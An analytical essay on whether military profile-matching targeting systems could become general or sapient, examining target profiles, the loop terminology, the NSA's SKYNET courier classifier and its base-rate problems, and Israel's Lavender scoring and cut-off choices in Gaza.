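# Could military systems that match people against target profiles become general or sapient?

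## What these systems do, and what narrow, general and sapient mean

Armed forces use software that compares data about people, vehicles and buildings with a description of a target. Some systems send a match to an officer, who decides whether to attack, while others send it straight to a weapon, which fires. Most of this software does one job, such as recognising an enemy radar or ranking telephone users by how closely their habits resemble those of suspected fighters. People ask whether such narrow tools could become able to reason across many tasks, or even have minds, and whether the dangers they fear from these systems depend on either change.

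People ask this partly because armies have begun to buy more capable models. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) cites an October 2024 memorandum in which the US government recognised a shift towards general-purpose AI tools. Officials have also started to describe models in words normally used for people. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that Claude, a language model from Anthropic, "has a soul", as Gizmodo reported in *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. He was complaining about the policy preferences that Anthropic had built into the model, so he may have meant little more than those preferences by "soul". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reasonably asked in reply under what definition a model has a soul.

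### Target profiles

A target profile is the set of measurable features that a system treats as marking a target. The term comes from the debate about weapons. In *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper from Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons policy, Richard Moyes described it as a pattern of sensor data that represents a target. He pointed out that every weapon that finds and strikes targets by itself must have one.

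A munition that hunts armoured vehicles uses a sensor to measure the heat coming off the ground below. A processor compares the shape of each warm patch with the shape of an armoured vehicle, which engineers stored in it beforehand, and the munition fires if the two match closely enough. A gunner with an ordinary artillery shell chooses where and when to strike, but the soldier who launches this munition chooses only a kind of target, and the sensor readings determine which vehicle it hits, where and when.

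A target profile is only a stand-in for the target, so it can also match people and objects that aren't targets. Moyes's clearest case is the anti-personnel mine, whose profile may consist of a spring that gives way under a weight of more than ten kilograms. The mine is meant for soldiers, but most children also weigh more than ten kilograms. Similarly, a weapon that detects the heat of vehicle engines will find civilian cars as readily as army trucks. Engineers can tighten a profile to exclude such cases, but the weapon will then miss real targets whose readings fall slightly outside it. The mine also shows that a device as simple as a spring, which has no intelligence, can apply a profile.

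Software can do the same with a person's records. Suppose an intelligence service holds data on who calls whom, when and from where. The software turns each person's records into numbers, compares them with the records of people the service already believes to be fighters, and scores how closely they match. Engineers call this kind of model a classifier, and they train it to put each input into a category or to score how well the input fits one.

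*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the Israeli system Lavender as working this way, based on journalists' interviews with intelligence analysts. Lavender reportedly combined phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flagged those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. These features are less closely tied to the target than an armoured vehicle's shape is, since a man who often changes address may be hiding or may have lost his home.

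### From finding a target to striking it

Matching is one part of a longer procedure, the targeting cycle. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sets out NATO's version, in which staff start with a large pool of candidates and narrow it by applying one filter after another. Put simply, it runs like this:

1. **Find.** Sensors, intercepted messages and analysts turn up something of interest, within the categories of target that political leaders have allowed.
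2. **Identify.** Analysts work out what the thing is, where it is and what it does for the enemy, and put it on a list of candidates.
3. **Verify.** Staff check how accurate and how fresh the intelligence is. They also check that the candidate is a lawful target under the law of armed conflict, the body of international law that governs the use of force in war.
4. **Approve.** Commanders rank the verified targets, weigh the expected harm to civilians and sign off the ones they want to attack.
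5. **Strike.** The crew confirms that the thing in front of it is the thing on the list, and then attacks.
6. **Assess.** Analysts examine whether the attack had the intended effect.

When a target appears suddenly, staff run through the same checks in a compressed form, often with less detail about what they are attacking.

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and gives people assessments or recommendations, but does not itself apply force. According to Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, such a system may describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, forecast something such as an enemy troop movement, or recommend a course of action, which can include nominating a target. Some of this software is old and simple. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision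 Support Systems*, give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn patterns from large volumes of data.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) defines the newer kind of decision-support software by six functions. The software takes in and organises many sorts of data, produces information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that follow a decision, gives different units a common picture, and connects directly to existing military systems. The automation matters most to the question of where decision support ends, because it can include writing and sending the order to a firing unit once somebody has decided. A person's decision may then be one of the few manual steps left in the chain. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn against reading too much into the word "support",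 because the software can also weaken its users' judgement.

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action once someone activates it. The US definition and the draft text in the United Nations talks are both based on this ability. Such a weapon enters the targeting cycle late. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies over an assigned area, picks up radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signals and attacks whatever matches. People decide in advance which radars count as hostile and where the weapon may search, but for each individual radar, the match takes the place of verification and approval. Sari thinks it is unrealistic, for now, to expect a weapon in the field to run the whole cycle alone, because it carries far less computing power and intelligence data than a headquarters has.

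These systems do not require AI. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts even mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because they are triggered when sensor readings match a general profile. Sari disagrees about mines, arguing that selecting a target means choosing among candidates, while a mine only reacts to whatever steps on it.

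On either view, the boundary between decision support and an autonomous weapon depends on whether a human makes a decision between the match and the use of force, so the same machine can fall on either side. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages without the operator. Article 36 (2024) similarly notes that either a human operator or a separate computer and sensor system can direct an armed drone at a particular target.

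### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human role by where a person stands in relation to "the loop", the process that leads to an attack. DiNapoli quotes definitions that the campaign group Human Rights Watch published in 2012. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon applies force only when a person commands it. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets while a person watches and can override it. With the human *out of* the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without any human input.

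The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to official US categories. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop. They include "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody steers after launch, because a person picks the target beforehand. According to the primer, the categories depend mainly on what the operator does and much less on how sophisticated the technology is, so even a crude weapon can be fully autonomous.

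DiNapoli thinks the phrases "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are no longer useful. A driver who steers and switches adaptive cruise control on and off is in the loop if the loop means driving as a whole, but on it if the loop means only the control of speed and distance. Military cases are just as ambiguous. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that will take direction from the pilot of a crewed one. That pilot might seem to be in the loop or on it, yet Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of it.

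A person can also be in the loop by any of the definitions and still control almost nothing. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) gives the example of someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information.

### Narrow, general, sapient, sentient

A narrow system is competent at only one task or a few related ones. Wood and colleagues describe two from intelligence work. Clearview AI's software recognises faces, while a Primer product picks Russian speech out of intercepted audio, translates it and summarises it. These tools have different weaknesses. A face-recognition tool may work worse for some ethnic groups than for others, while an audio tool may mistake a harmless local expression for something suspicious. Wood and colleagues conclude that people should name the particular system they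 mean and avoid the word "AI" wherever they can.

A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The usual example is large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write, translate, summarise and program. General intelligence is a stronger notion, meaning competence across most of the tasks people can do, including new ones. DiNapoli uses a coarser split, in which every tool short of human-level intelligence counts as narrow. This groups face matchers with language models, although replacing one with the other would be a substantial change for an army.

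A platform made of narrow parts can also look general. MetaConstellation, made by the US company Palantir, draws on satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. Wood and colleagues describe it as a collection of models, some of which detect objects in images while others process text, with an interface that lets users ask questions in plain English. Much of its breadth comes from the number of its components.

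Sapience is the capacity to understand, judge and act for reasons. A weight pressing on a mine's spring causes the mine to explode, but the mine has no reason for exploding. A soldier acts for a reason when she recognizes that an approaching truck is an ambulance and concludes that she ought to hold fire. Competence does not settle whether a system is sapient, since a machine might produce the right answers in many fields without understanding any of them.

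Sentience is the capacity to have felt experiences, such as pain. A mouse very probably feels pain but cannot judge whether an order is lawful, so it is probably sentient but not sapient in this sense. It is harder to find an example of sapience without sentience, but we can imagine a machine that understands the case for and against an attack, refuses to carry it out for a good reason, and feels nothing. Some philosophers think such a machine is impossible because they doubt that real understanding could exist without experience.

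### Three ways a system can change

When somebody warns that a targeting system will become "more intelligent", the warning may refer to any of three changes.

**(a) The trained model itself becomes general.** A classifier that began by scoring phone records would start planning, or reasoning about other subjects, without anyone adding another model to it. One argument against this is that a classifier stays narrow because it learns only to sort or score its inputs. Moyes discussed a more modest possibility, a weapon that constructs its own target profiles instead of applying one that people encoded beforehand. A weapon could do that and still perform only one task. He noted that Germany had proposed a definition of autonomous weapons that covered only systems able to "reason and decide" how best to reach their goals.

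**(b) People add or substitute a general-purpose model.** Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for destroying a target. The company had reportedly trained it on material including military doctrine and the law of armed conflict. Here the general ability comes from outside the original system. The old classifier may keep producing the same scores while a language model reads them, combines them with other reports and drafts a plan.

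**(c) The system gets more authority without more intelligence.** When a Patriot crew switches from manual to auto-fire, it hands the decision to engage to the system, but the system's ability to identify aircraft stays the same. Commanders can make a similar change by dropping a rule that an officer must approve each match.

These changes can happen together, which makes them easy to confuse. An army might connect a language model to a scoring tool and, in the same month, drop a check by officers. If strikes then come twice as fast, either change alone could explain the increase.

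## SKYNET: what a classifier trained on phone records can learn

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had a program called SKYNET that looked for Al Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. It shares its name with the military computer system in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war to wipe out humanity. In May 2015, the news site The Intercept published slides about the program leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The slides show in unusual detail how the agency built and tested a classifier for finding people, which makes them useful for examining whether such a model could become general by itself.

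### From phone records to a score

SKYNET used phone metadata, which covers calls and locations but not what people say. The NSA got these records in bulk from Pakistan's major phone companies. Part of the program was ordinary searching. In *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics*, which The Intercept published in 2015, NSA staff listed questions such as who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month, and whom the traveller called on arrival. They also listed habits they considered suspicious, including often swapping SIM cards or switching off the phone, and only receiving calls.

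The classifier learned from examples, so nobody had to write questions for it. *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, a June 2012 slide deck that The Intercept published in 2015, describes how analysts used a handful of couriers' phones to look for others that "behave similarly". They turned each phone's records into 80 numbers, called features, that described its travel, contacts and daily routine. One feature was the number of different cell towers the phone had used, because couriers travelled more than most people.

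They had seven examples of courier phones, each identified by its number and SIM card. For comparison, they drew 100,000 phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

They trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on these examples. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The first question might be whether a phone used more than thirty cell towers last month and, if so, the next might be whether it made fewer than five calls. To build a tree, the training algorithm tries many possible questions on the examples, keeps the one that best separates couriers from everyone else, and repeats this within each resulting group. Each tree gets a different random sample of examples and features, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. To score a new phone, the software runs its 80 numbers through every tree and counts how many classify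 it as a courier's.

The analysts tested the forest by leaving out one courier phone at a time, training on the other six and scoring the one left out. They set a cut-off that would catch half of the couriers and counted how many of the random phones also passed it. The forest let through 0.18% of the random phones, compared with 20% for an earlier, simpler detector that measured how close each phone was to the average courier. The analysts then added more examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, which lowered the false-alarm rate to 0.008%.

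### Why a tiny error rate still flags thousands of people

The analysts ran their classifiers on about 55 million phone identifiers. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* pointed out that a false-alarm rate of 0.18% would produce about 99,000 false alarms. The better rate of 0.008% would produce about 4,400.

How bad this is depends on how many couriers there were to find, which the slides don't give. Suppose that 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers. A cut-off that catches half of them finds 500. With the 0.18% rate, the share of flagged phones that really belong to couriers is then

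500 ÷ (500 + 0.0018 × 54,999,000) ≈ 0.005,

or about one in 200. The same calculation for all three versions gives:

| Version | False-alarm rate | Phones wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct, if 1,000 phones are couriers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | 11 million | 1 in 22,000 |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Random forest with added examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1 in 10 |

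For half of the flags to be correct, Pakistan would have to have about 197,000 courier phones at the 0.18% rate, or 8,800 at the 0.008% rate. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) traces SKYNET's mistakes to the base-rate fallacy, in which people consider a test's accuracy but forget how rare its target is. The textbook example is a 99% accurate HIV test. If doctors give it to randomly chosen people, a large share of the positive results will be wrong because so few of those people have the virus.

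These totals assume that the agency would treat every phone above the cut-off as suspect, and the slides don't show it doing so. The analysts instead looked at the 500 highest-scoring phones, of which 21 were already under surveillance. A random draw of 500 would have contained fewer than one on average, so the classifier found phones that interested the agency much more often than chance would. But the other 479 were not under surveillance, and a phone under surveillance need not be a courier's. According to The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015), the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

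The journalist in that headline is Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The analysts presented his phone as the highest-scoring of those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. On their slide, they described him as a member of Al Qaeda and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied being a member. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militant leaders, so it isn't surprising that his travel and calls resembled a courier's.

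Zaidan, often cited as SKYNET's false positive, already had a number on a US terrorist watch list, so the government probably suspected him before SKYNET scored him. And if the classifier's job was to find phones that behaved like couriers' phones, it may have done that job correctly. The mistake would then be treating similar behaviour as evidence of membership, and a more accurate classifier would not correct it.

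### The dispute over the test

The best-known critic of SKYNET is Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who commented on the slides for Ars Technica. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, he said that random forests are a good method, but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation was inadequate.

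His complaint about validation, quoted in Popular Science, is that the analysts' figures are worthless if they tested the model on the same records they had trained it on. A random forest can come close to memorising its training examples. If a phone was labelled "not a courier" in training, the forest will tend to give it a low score in testing, so the false-alarm rate will look lower than it really is. The analysts did leave each courier phone out of the training data before testing on it, but nothing in their slides indicates that they did the same for the random phones. If they reused those phones, the true number of false alarms could be well above 99,000. Lecture notes on data mining from Carnegie Mellon University list SKYNET, without qualification, among projects that inadvertently failed to test on properly separate data.

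Seven couriers were too few for a reliable test, even a properly separated one. The cut-off was set to catch half of them, three or four phones, so it depended on the score of roughly one courier in the middle of the group. A false-alarm rate of 0.008% among 100,000 random phones is only eight phones. The analysts' other measure, the mean reciprocal rank, got worse when they added the extra examples. It averages one divided by each hidden courier's place in the ranking, and it fell from about 1/10 to 1/14. It is therefore far from clear that those examples improved the classifier as much as the headline false-alarm rate suggests.

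Another problem is that the analysts had picked the extra examples partly because their travel looked interesting, so the forest may have learned what NSA analysts find interesting as much as what couriers do. The notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe a student project that went wrong in a similar way. Its classifier sorted microscope images of tissue into healthy and diseased very accurately, until the students tried it on new images. It had learned to detect the direction of the light, because the pathologists had lit all the healthy samples from the left and all the diseased ones from the right.

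Ball's critics mostly argue that the test matters less than he suggests, because the agency probably didn't act on the scores alone. They mostly don't defend the test itself. Jim Treinen, a security researcher who shared some of Ball's worries about the small training set, told SC Magazine that the algorithm was more likely advisory and that he would expect, or at least "would hope", that human analysts made the final decisions. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also says it is more likely that such scores were one source among several. The NSA's slides give this reading some support. The courier deck calls its results preliminary, and the other deck includes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the travel reports.

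This is a reasonable reply to the claim that an algorithm was killing thousands of people. It is a weaker defence of the classifier, because an analyst who believes the false-alarm rate is 0.008% will give too much weight to a high score.

### What the scores led to

Nobody has publicly shown that a SKYNET score led to a drone strike. The Intercept asked the NSA how it used the program's results, and the agency declined to answer. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he wasn't speaking about SKYNET in particular. It is unclear whether the agency improved the classifier after 2012 or abandoned it.

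Anwar and Klonowska (2025), in *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects*, go further, stating that drones targeted some of the people on the SKYNET list. They relied mostly on The Intercept's 2015 report, which links metadata to drone strikes in general but doesn't connect any strike to a SKYNET score. Zaidan sued the US government, alleging that the program had put him on a list of people to kill. A federal judge dismissed his claim in 2018, finding the link between the SKYNET list and the kill list speculative and noting that Zaidan had not alleged a strike on anyone SKYNET had listed. The ruling doesn't prove that no such strike took place, because Zaidan had no access to the government's records and the judge was deciding only whether he had alleged enough to sue.

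The missing information matters because the same score can be nearly harmless or deadly depending on how people use it. Wood and colleagues observe that a tool for sorting intelligence and a tool for nominating targets can make exactly the same mistakes, and that only the significance of the output differs. If SKYNET gave analysts a list of phones to examine, 99,000 false alarms would waste their time and seriously invade people's privacy. Just Security argues that if officers had taken targets straight from the list, the legal problems would have been nearly identical to those of autonomous weapons, even with humans formally in the loop. A high score also doesn't establish that someone is a lawful target, because belonging to a suspect network is not enough by itself and much depends on what the person does.

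### The argument that a classifier stays narrow

All of these dangers are compatible with SKYNET's classifier being very limited. Could it have become less limited, and started to reason about matters other than couriers? The argument that it could not has four premises:

1. **Its output has a fixed form.** Whatever records go in, a single score comes out.
2. **Training rewards only that output.** The algorithm keeps a question if it helps to separate couriers from other phones, and for no other reason.
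3. **It has no means of acting.** It can't send a message, run another program or order a strike. It produces a ranking, which people read.
4. **It has no power to change its own task.** People choose the features, supply the examples and decide when to train it again.

More data can improve a classifier's score but can't give it a new ability. This fits the NSA's experiments, in which the reported false-alarm rate fell by a factor of 2,500 between the first detector and the last, but the last one still only ranked phones.

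Even the improvement isn't guaranteed. Couriers may change their habits, for instance after reading about SKYNET in the news, which would make old records misleading. The Carnegie Mellon University notes give the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from web searches and stopped working when the relation between searches and illness changed.

The third and fourth premises support the conclusion less than they might seem to. They limit how the classifier can act, but a model could in principle learn a great deal without being able to act on it. Whether the classifier is *narrow* therefore depends on the first two premises, which face a serious objection.

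### The objection from language models

Language models also learn from one simple task, which in the main stage of training is to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a stretch of text. A model's output always has the same form, a probability for every possible token, and training rewards only better predictions. The model can't act until engineers connect it to other software, and it doesn't choose its own task. All four premises are therefore true of language models, and the argument as it stands would imply that they are narrow too, but models trained this way became general-purpose.

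The usual reply is that the breadth of the data and output matters more than the simplicity of the objective. A model predicts the rest of a French translation better if it has learned French, and the last line of a calculation better if it has learned arithmetic. Because people write about almost everything, almost any skill helps predict some of the text. A text model can also output an answer to nearly any question, while a courier score shows only how much a phone resembles a courier's.

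This reply is close to decisive for SKYNET's random forest. A forest compares 80 numbers with fixed thresholds and returns a share of votes. With a million more trees and a billion more records, it would still turn 80 numbers about a phone into one score. Nobody could ask it about another subject, because none of its 80 inputs could carry the question. Its training also gave it very little to learn from. Picking out seven phones among some 100,000 takes about 104 bits of information, the storage needed for 13 letters of plain English text. A language model gets a new answer to learn from at every token in a vast collection of writing.

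The reply is less secure for other kinds of model. Nobody knows how broad the data must be before general abilities appear, and researchers worked out much of this explanation only after language models had surprised them. Suppose an agency replaced the forest with a large neural network, gave it the full sequence of every phone's calls and movements, and trained it to predict what came next. The network would probably learn a lot about how people work, travel and keep in touch. It is hard to see how it would learn law or chemistry from such records, but its limits are less certain than the forest's. If the agency added the text of people's messages, the network would in effect become a language model. In both cases, though, engineers would have replaced the classifier with a different model trained on a broader task.

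One could also answer the objection by denying that language models are general. Wood and colleagues argue that these models have no model of the world and only generate the most plausible next tokens, so everything they produce is a fabrication, even when it happens to be true. This may be a reason to doubt that language models understand what they write, but it is a poor reason to call them narrow, because generality depends on what a system can do. A program that runs correctly is useful however the model arrived at it. Wood and colleagues also infer what the trained model must be like inside from what training rewards. The simple argument for narrowness contains the same mistake, since a simple reward doesn't determine what the model is like inside.

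### Judging particular systems

A random forest and a language model are both "AI", and both learn from a simple objective, but the question of whether they could be general has a different answer for each. This supports Wood and colleagues' advice to judge particular systems. They add that the word "intelligence" can influence how people see a system's capabilities. The name SKYNET surely has a stronger influence.

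Wood and colleagues give an example of such an examination, using a South Korean anti-tank missile. The manufacturer advertised that the missile's algorithm was trained on more than 800,000 frames of images. Wood and colleagues calculated that these frames would make less than ten hours of film, and asked whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The conversion is rough, since carefully chosen still images vary more than consecutive frames of film, but it replaces a vague claim about AI with something a buyer can check. For SKYNET, the corresponding facts are the seven courier phones and the uncertainty about whether training and testing were kept separate.

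Particular systems also show the difference between what a model can do and what people use it for. Wood and colleagues describe GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon tool that uses a language model mainly to search the department's enormous body of policy documents. They think it raises few concerns, because staff use it much more to find texts than to write them. The model may have far broader abilities than SKYNET's random forest had, but a mistake in a document search is usually much less serious than a mistake about who is a terrorist.

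The problem with this approach is that systems change without being renamed. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that a system built on other methods may use a language model for some functions. If the NSA had added one to SKYNET, the system would have needed a new assessment, even under the same name.

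## Lavender: how scores became a list of people to strike

Israeli intelligence officers have described the whole process that led from a Lavender score to a bombing, whereas no public record ties a SKYNET score to a drone strike. The officers spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military rejects much of what they said. Their accounts concern the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Six of the officers spoke to Yuval Abraham, whose *‘Lavender’* (2024) appeared in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call.

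### From a score to a strike

Lavender came out of Unit 8200, the Israeli counterpart of the NSA. The military developed it in 2020, according to three people who spoke to the Washington Post, whose report The Jerusalem Post summarised. They said that changing address often, being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or appearing in Hamas files could raise a person's score.

Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who published a paper on Lavender with the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock in June 2026, called the system's method positive-unlabelled learning in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Developers use this method when they have some confirmed examples of what they want to find and a large amount of unlabelled data. In Lavender's case, the confirmed examples were known militants and the unlabelled data covered everyone else in Gaza.

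SKYNET's analysts assumed that none of the phones they sampled at random belonged to a courier. Positive-unlabelled learning doesn't need that assumption, because it allows for some militants among the unlabelled people. But it leaves the developers with no confirmed civilians to test on, so they can't tell how often the program marks the wrong person unless somebody checks a sample by hand.

The software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. A score of 80 therefore does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that someone is a militant. Somebody had to choose a cut-off score, and the people above it became suspects. The Guardian (2024), which received the officers' accounts before publication, reported that four of the six said the list reached as many as 37,000 men at one stage early in the war, or about 1.6% of Gaza's roughly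 2.3 million people.

An officer then looked at each name. One officer told Abraham that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the marked person was male. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the men on the list so that the army could bomb them once they entered their family homes. The officers said the army preferred to strike there because it was easier to find people at home than during military activity.

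Where's Daddy? had the easiest task of these systems. It only had to detect whether a man already on the list had reached a known address, not identify who was a militant. But using it to time strikes largely determined who else would be in the building when the bomb fell.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings, tunnels and other structures that may have a military use. The military first used it in an operation in 2021. That year the military also introduced Fire Factory, a system for planning air strikes quickly, which Sylvia describes in the IEMed yearbook (2025). The Washington Post's account separates systems for people from systems for places less clearly, describing the Gospel as an umbrella system that analysts could query and that took in estimates from the various other algorithms.

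### The military's account and the anonymous sources

In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the Israeli military (IDF, 2024) calls Lavender "a general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. The military presumably means that analysts can use it for many inquiries, as they could a spreadsheet. The term doesn't mean that Lavender contains a general-purpose model. The account, last updated in October 2026, covers Lavender and the Gospel but doesn't mention the Where's Daddy? system.

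According to the military, an analyst must examine the intelligence on each person, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It added more specific denials in October 2026, which Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, set out point by point. The main disagreements are these:

| Reported point | Who reported it | The military's answer |
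|---|---|---|
| Lavender listed up to 37,000 men | Four of the six officers | Lavender is not a list of people eligible for attack |
| Checking a name took about 20 seconds | One officer, about his own work | An analyst must examine each target and a second officer must approve it |
| About 10% of the marked people were mistakes | Officers, citing an internal check | These tools reduce the risk of errors |
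| The training data included civil defence workers | One person who worked with the developers | No specific answer in its published account |
| The army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior member | Anonymous officers | Directives never gave automatic authorisation for a fixed number |

All the points in the middle column come from anonymous sources. However, several of the military's answers describe its rules, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts can be true. For example, a directive may require an analyst to examine every target, and a hurried analyst may comply by glancing at the screen for 20 seconds.

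The same goes for the dispute over whether Lavender is a database or a list. If an officer sorts a database of people by score, picks a cut-off and passes on the names above it for attack, the database becomes a target list without any change to the software. Even Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, accepts that Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon, because a human decides separately whether to strike.

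The Washington Post's later evidence is more independent than some of the rest, because its sources confirmed the scoring to a different newsroom. The documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered in September 2026 and draws on interviews with 24 soldiers. Abraham directed it with Rachel Szor, and the two write in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so the 24 may include some of the original six. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that officers in the documentary describe finding targets with data from thousands of hacked phones, and say that the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone were enough to trigger an airstrike.

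The military replied that these witnesses knew only the early, intelligence-gathering stages of targeting. According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the military also objected that the film cites no directives or records and gives no dates or places for the strikes it describes. The military based its reply on a representative's account of a public screening, because the filmmakers had declined to give it a copy.

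Its objection is a good one against claims about how many civilians a particular strike was expected to kill, since an intelligence officer may have seen only a first estimate that planners later revised. It is weaker against claims about how Lavender scored people and how long anyone spent checking the results, because both belong to the intelligence stage, which these officers would have known best. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that the tools were used more for speed than for accuracy, but also that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

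### What a cut-off does

Since nearly everyone had a score, the length of the list depended on where somebody set the cut-off. Suppose that a cut-off of 80 produced the reported 37,000 names, of which the reported 10% were wrong. The other figures in this table are invented to show what happens when someone moves the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Names on the list | Wrong names | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
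| 90 | 15,000 | 450 | 3% |
| 80 | 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% |
| 70 | 60,000 | 15,200 | 25% |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 70 makes the list 62% longer but quadruples the number of mistakes, because the new names are weaker matches. Half of the 23,000 people it adds are mistakes. An officer who looked only at the error rate for the whole list would see one mistake in four and underestimate the harm of lowering the cut-off.

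All three rows use the same model, and the choice between them depends on how many wrong names an army will accept in order to catch more militants. Stop Killer Robots points out that the law of armed conflict requires a force to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The law doesn't express this doubt as a percentage, so whoever sets a cut-off is in effect deciding how much doubt to ignore, perhaps without thinking of it as a legal decision.

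Lavender's 10% error rate is a share of the names on its list, so it isn't comparable with SKYNET's false-alarm rates, which were shares of all the innocent people scored. Calculated SKYNET's way, 3,700 mistakes among some 2.3 million people is about 0.16%, close to the 0.18% the NSA reported for its first random forest. A far larger share of the names would still be correct on Lavender's list than on SKYNET's, because militants are much more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

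Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported that the intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's results and found them 90% accurate, and that the army then approved extensive use. If the unit checked 300 names, for example, the 10% error rate would have a margin of error from sampling alone of about 3.4 percentage points either way, or some 1,250 people on a list of 37,000.

How the checkers defined a correct answer matters more. If they counted anyone who worked for a Hamas-run ministry as a Hamas operative, they marked some civilians as correct results, and the real error rate was higher than the reported one. The reported rate would also have become out of date whenever somebody lowered the cut-off score.

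### Civil defence workers in the training data

There is some reason to think that the developers used a loose definition. Fortune (2024) relayed a claim that Lavender's training data included civil defence workers, who put out fires and dig survivors from rubble. The claim came from a source who had worked with the team that trained the system. GZERO Media quotes the same source as saying that some of the data came from staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, "who aren't considered militants".

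Such a choice affects many more people than the workers in the data, because a classifier learns to identify militants only from its labelled examples. A rescue worker, for instance, might call colleagues at all hours, hurry to places that the air force has just bombed, and keep in touch with officials in a government that Hamas runs. If developers label him a militant, the software will treat those habits as signs of militancy and raise the scores of ambulance drivers, municipal engineers and others outside the training data who behave in the same way.

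A better algorithm wouldn't correct this mistake and might reproduce it more faithfully. Ordinary testing could also hide it. If the developers held back some of the mislabelled workers from training and used them to test the program, the test would count flagging them as correct.

The claim about civil defence workers comes from a single anonymous source, and nobody outside the military knows how many such workers the data contained. A few among thousands of real fighters would have had little effect. Human Rights Watch (2024) found more broadly that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

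### How the army widened its targets

The biggest changes the officers described were to the army's rules. Before the war, according to Abraham, the army would bomb someone at home, accepting that others would die, only if the target was a senior commander. After 7 October it extended the practice to every member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including the most junior. This is mission creep, the gradual extension of a system to uses, targets or powers beyond those it was introduced for, although here it was abrupt.

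The military interprets the law to mean that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, whatever his rank. But the law also forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and killing a new recruit brings much less advantage than killing a brigade commander. The officers said that commanders nevertheless permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior member, and more than 100 to kill a senior commander, according to Abraham's article. One person in *NAZA* put the limits at 20 and 200. The military denies that any such automatic allowance existed.

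Widening the definition of a target also meant there were more names to check. One person spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour per name, the job would take 18,500 hours, or around nine working years. The army could have assigned more people, shortened the list or attacked more slowly. According to the officers, it gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists and didn't require anyone to examine the raw intelligence behind a name.
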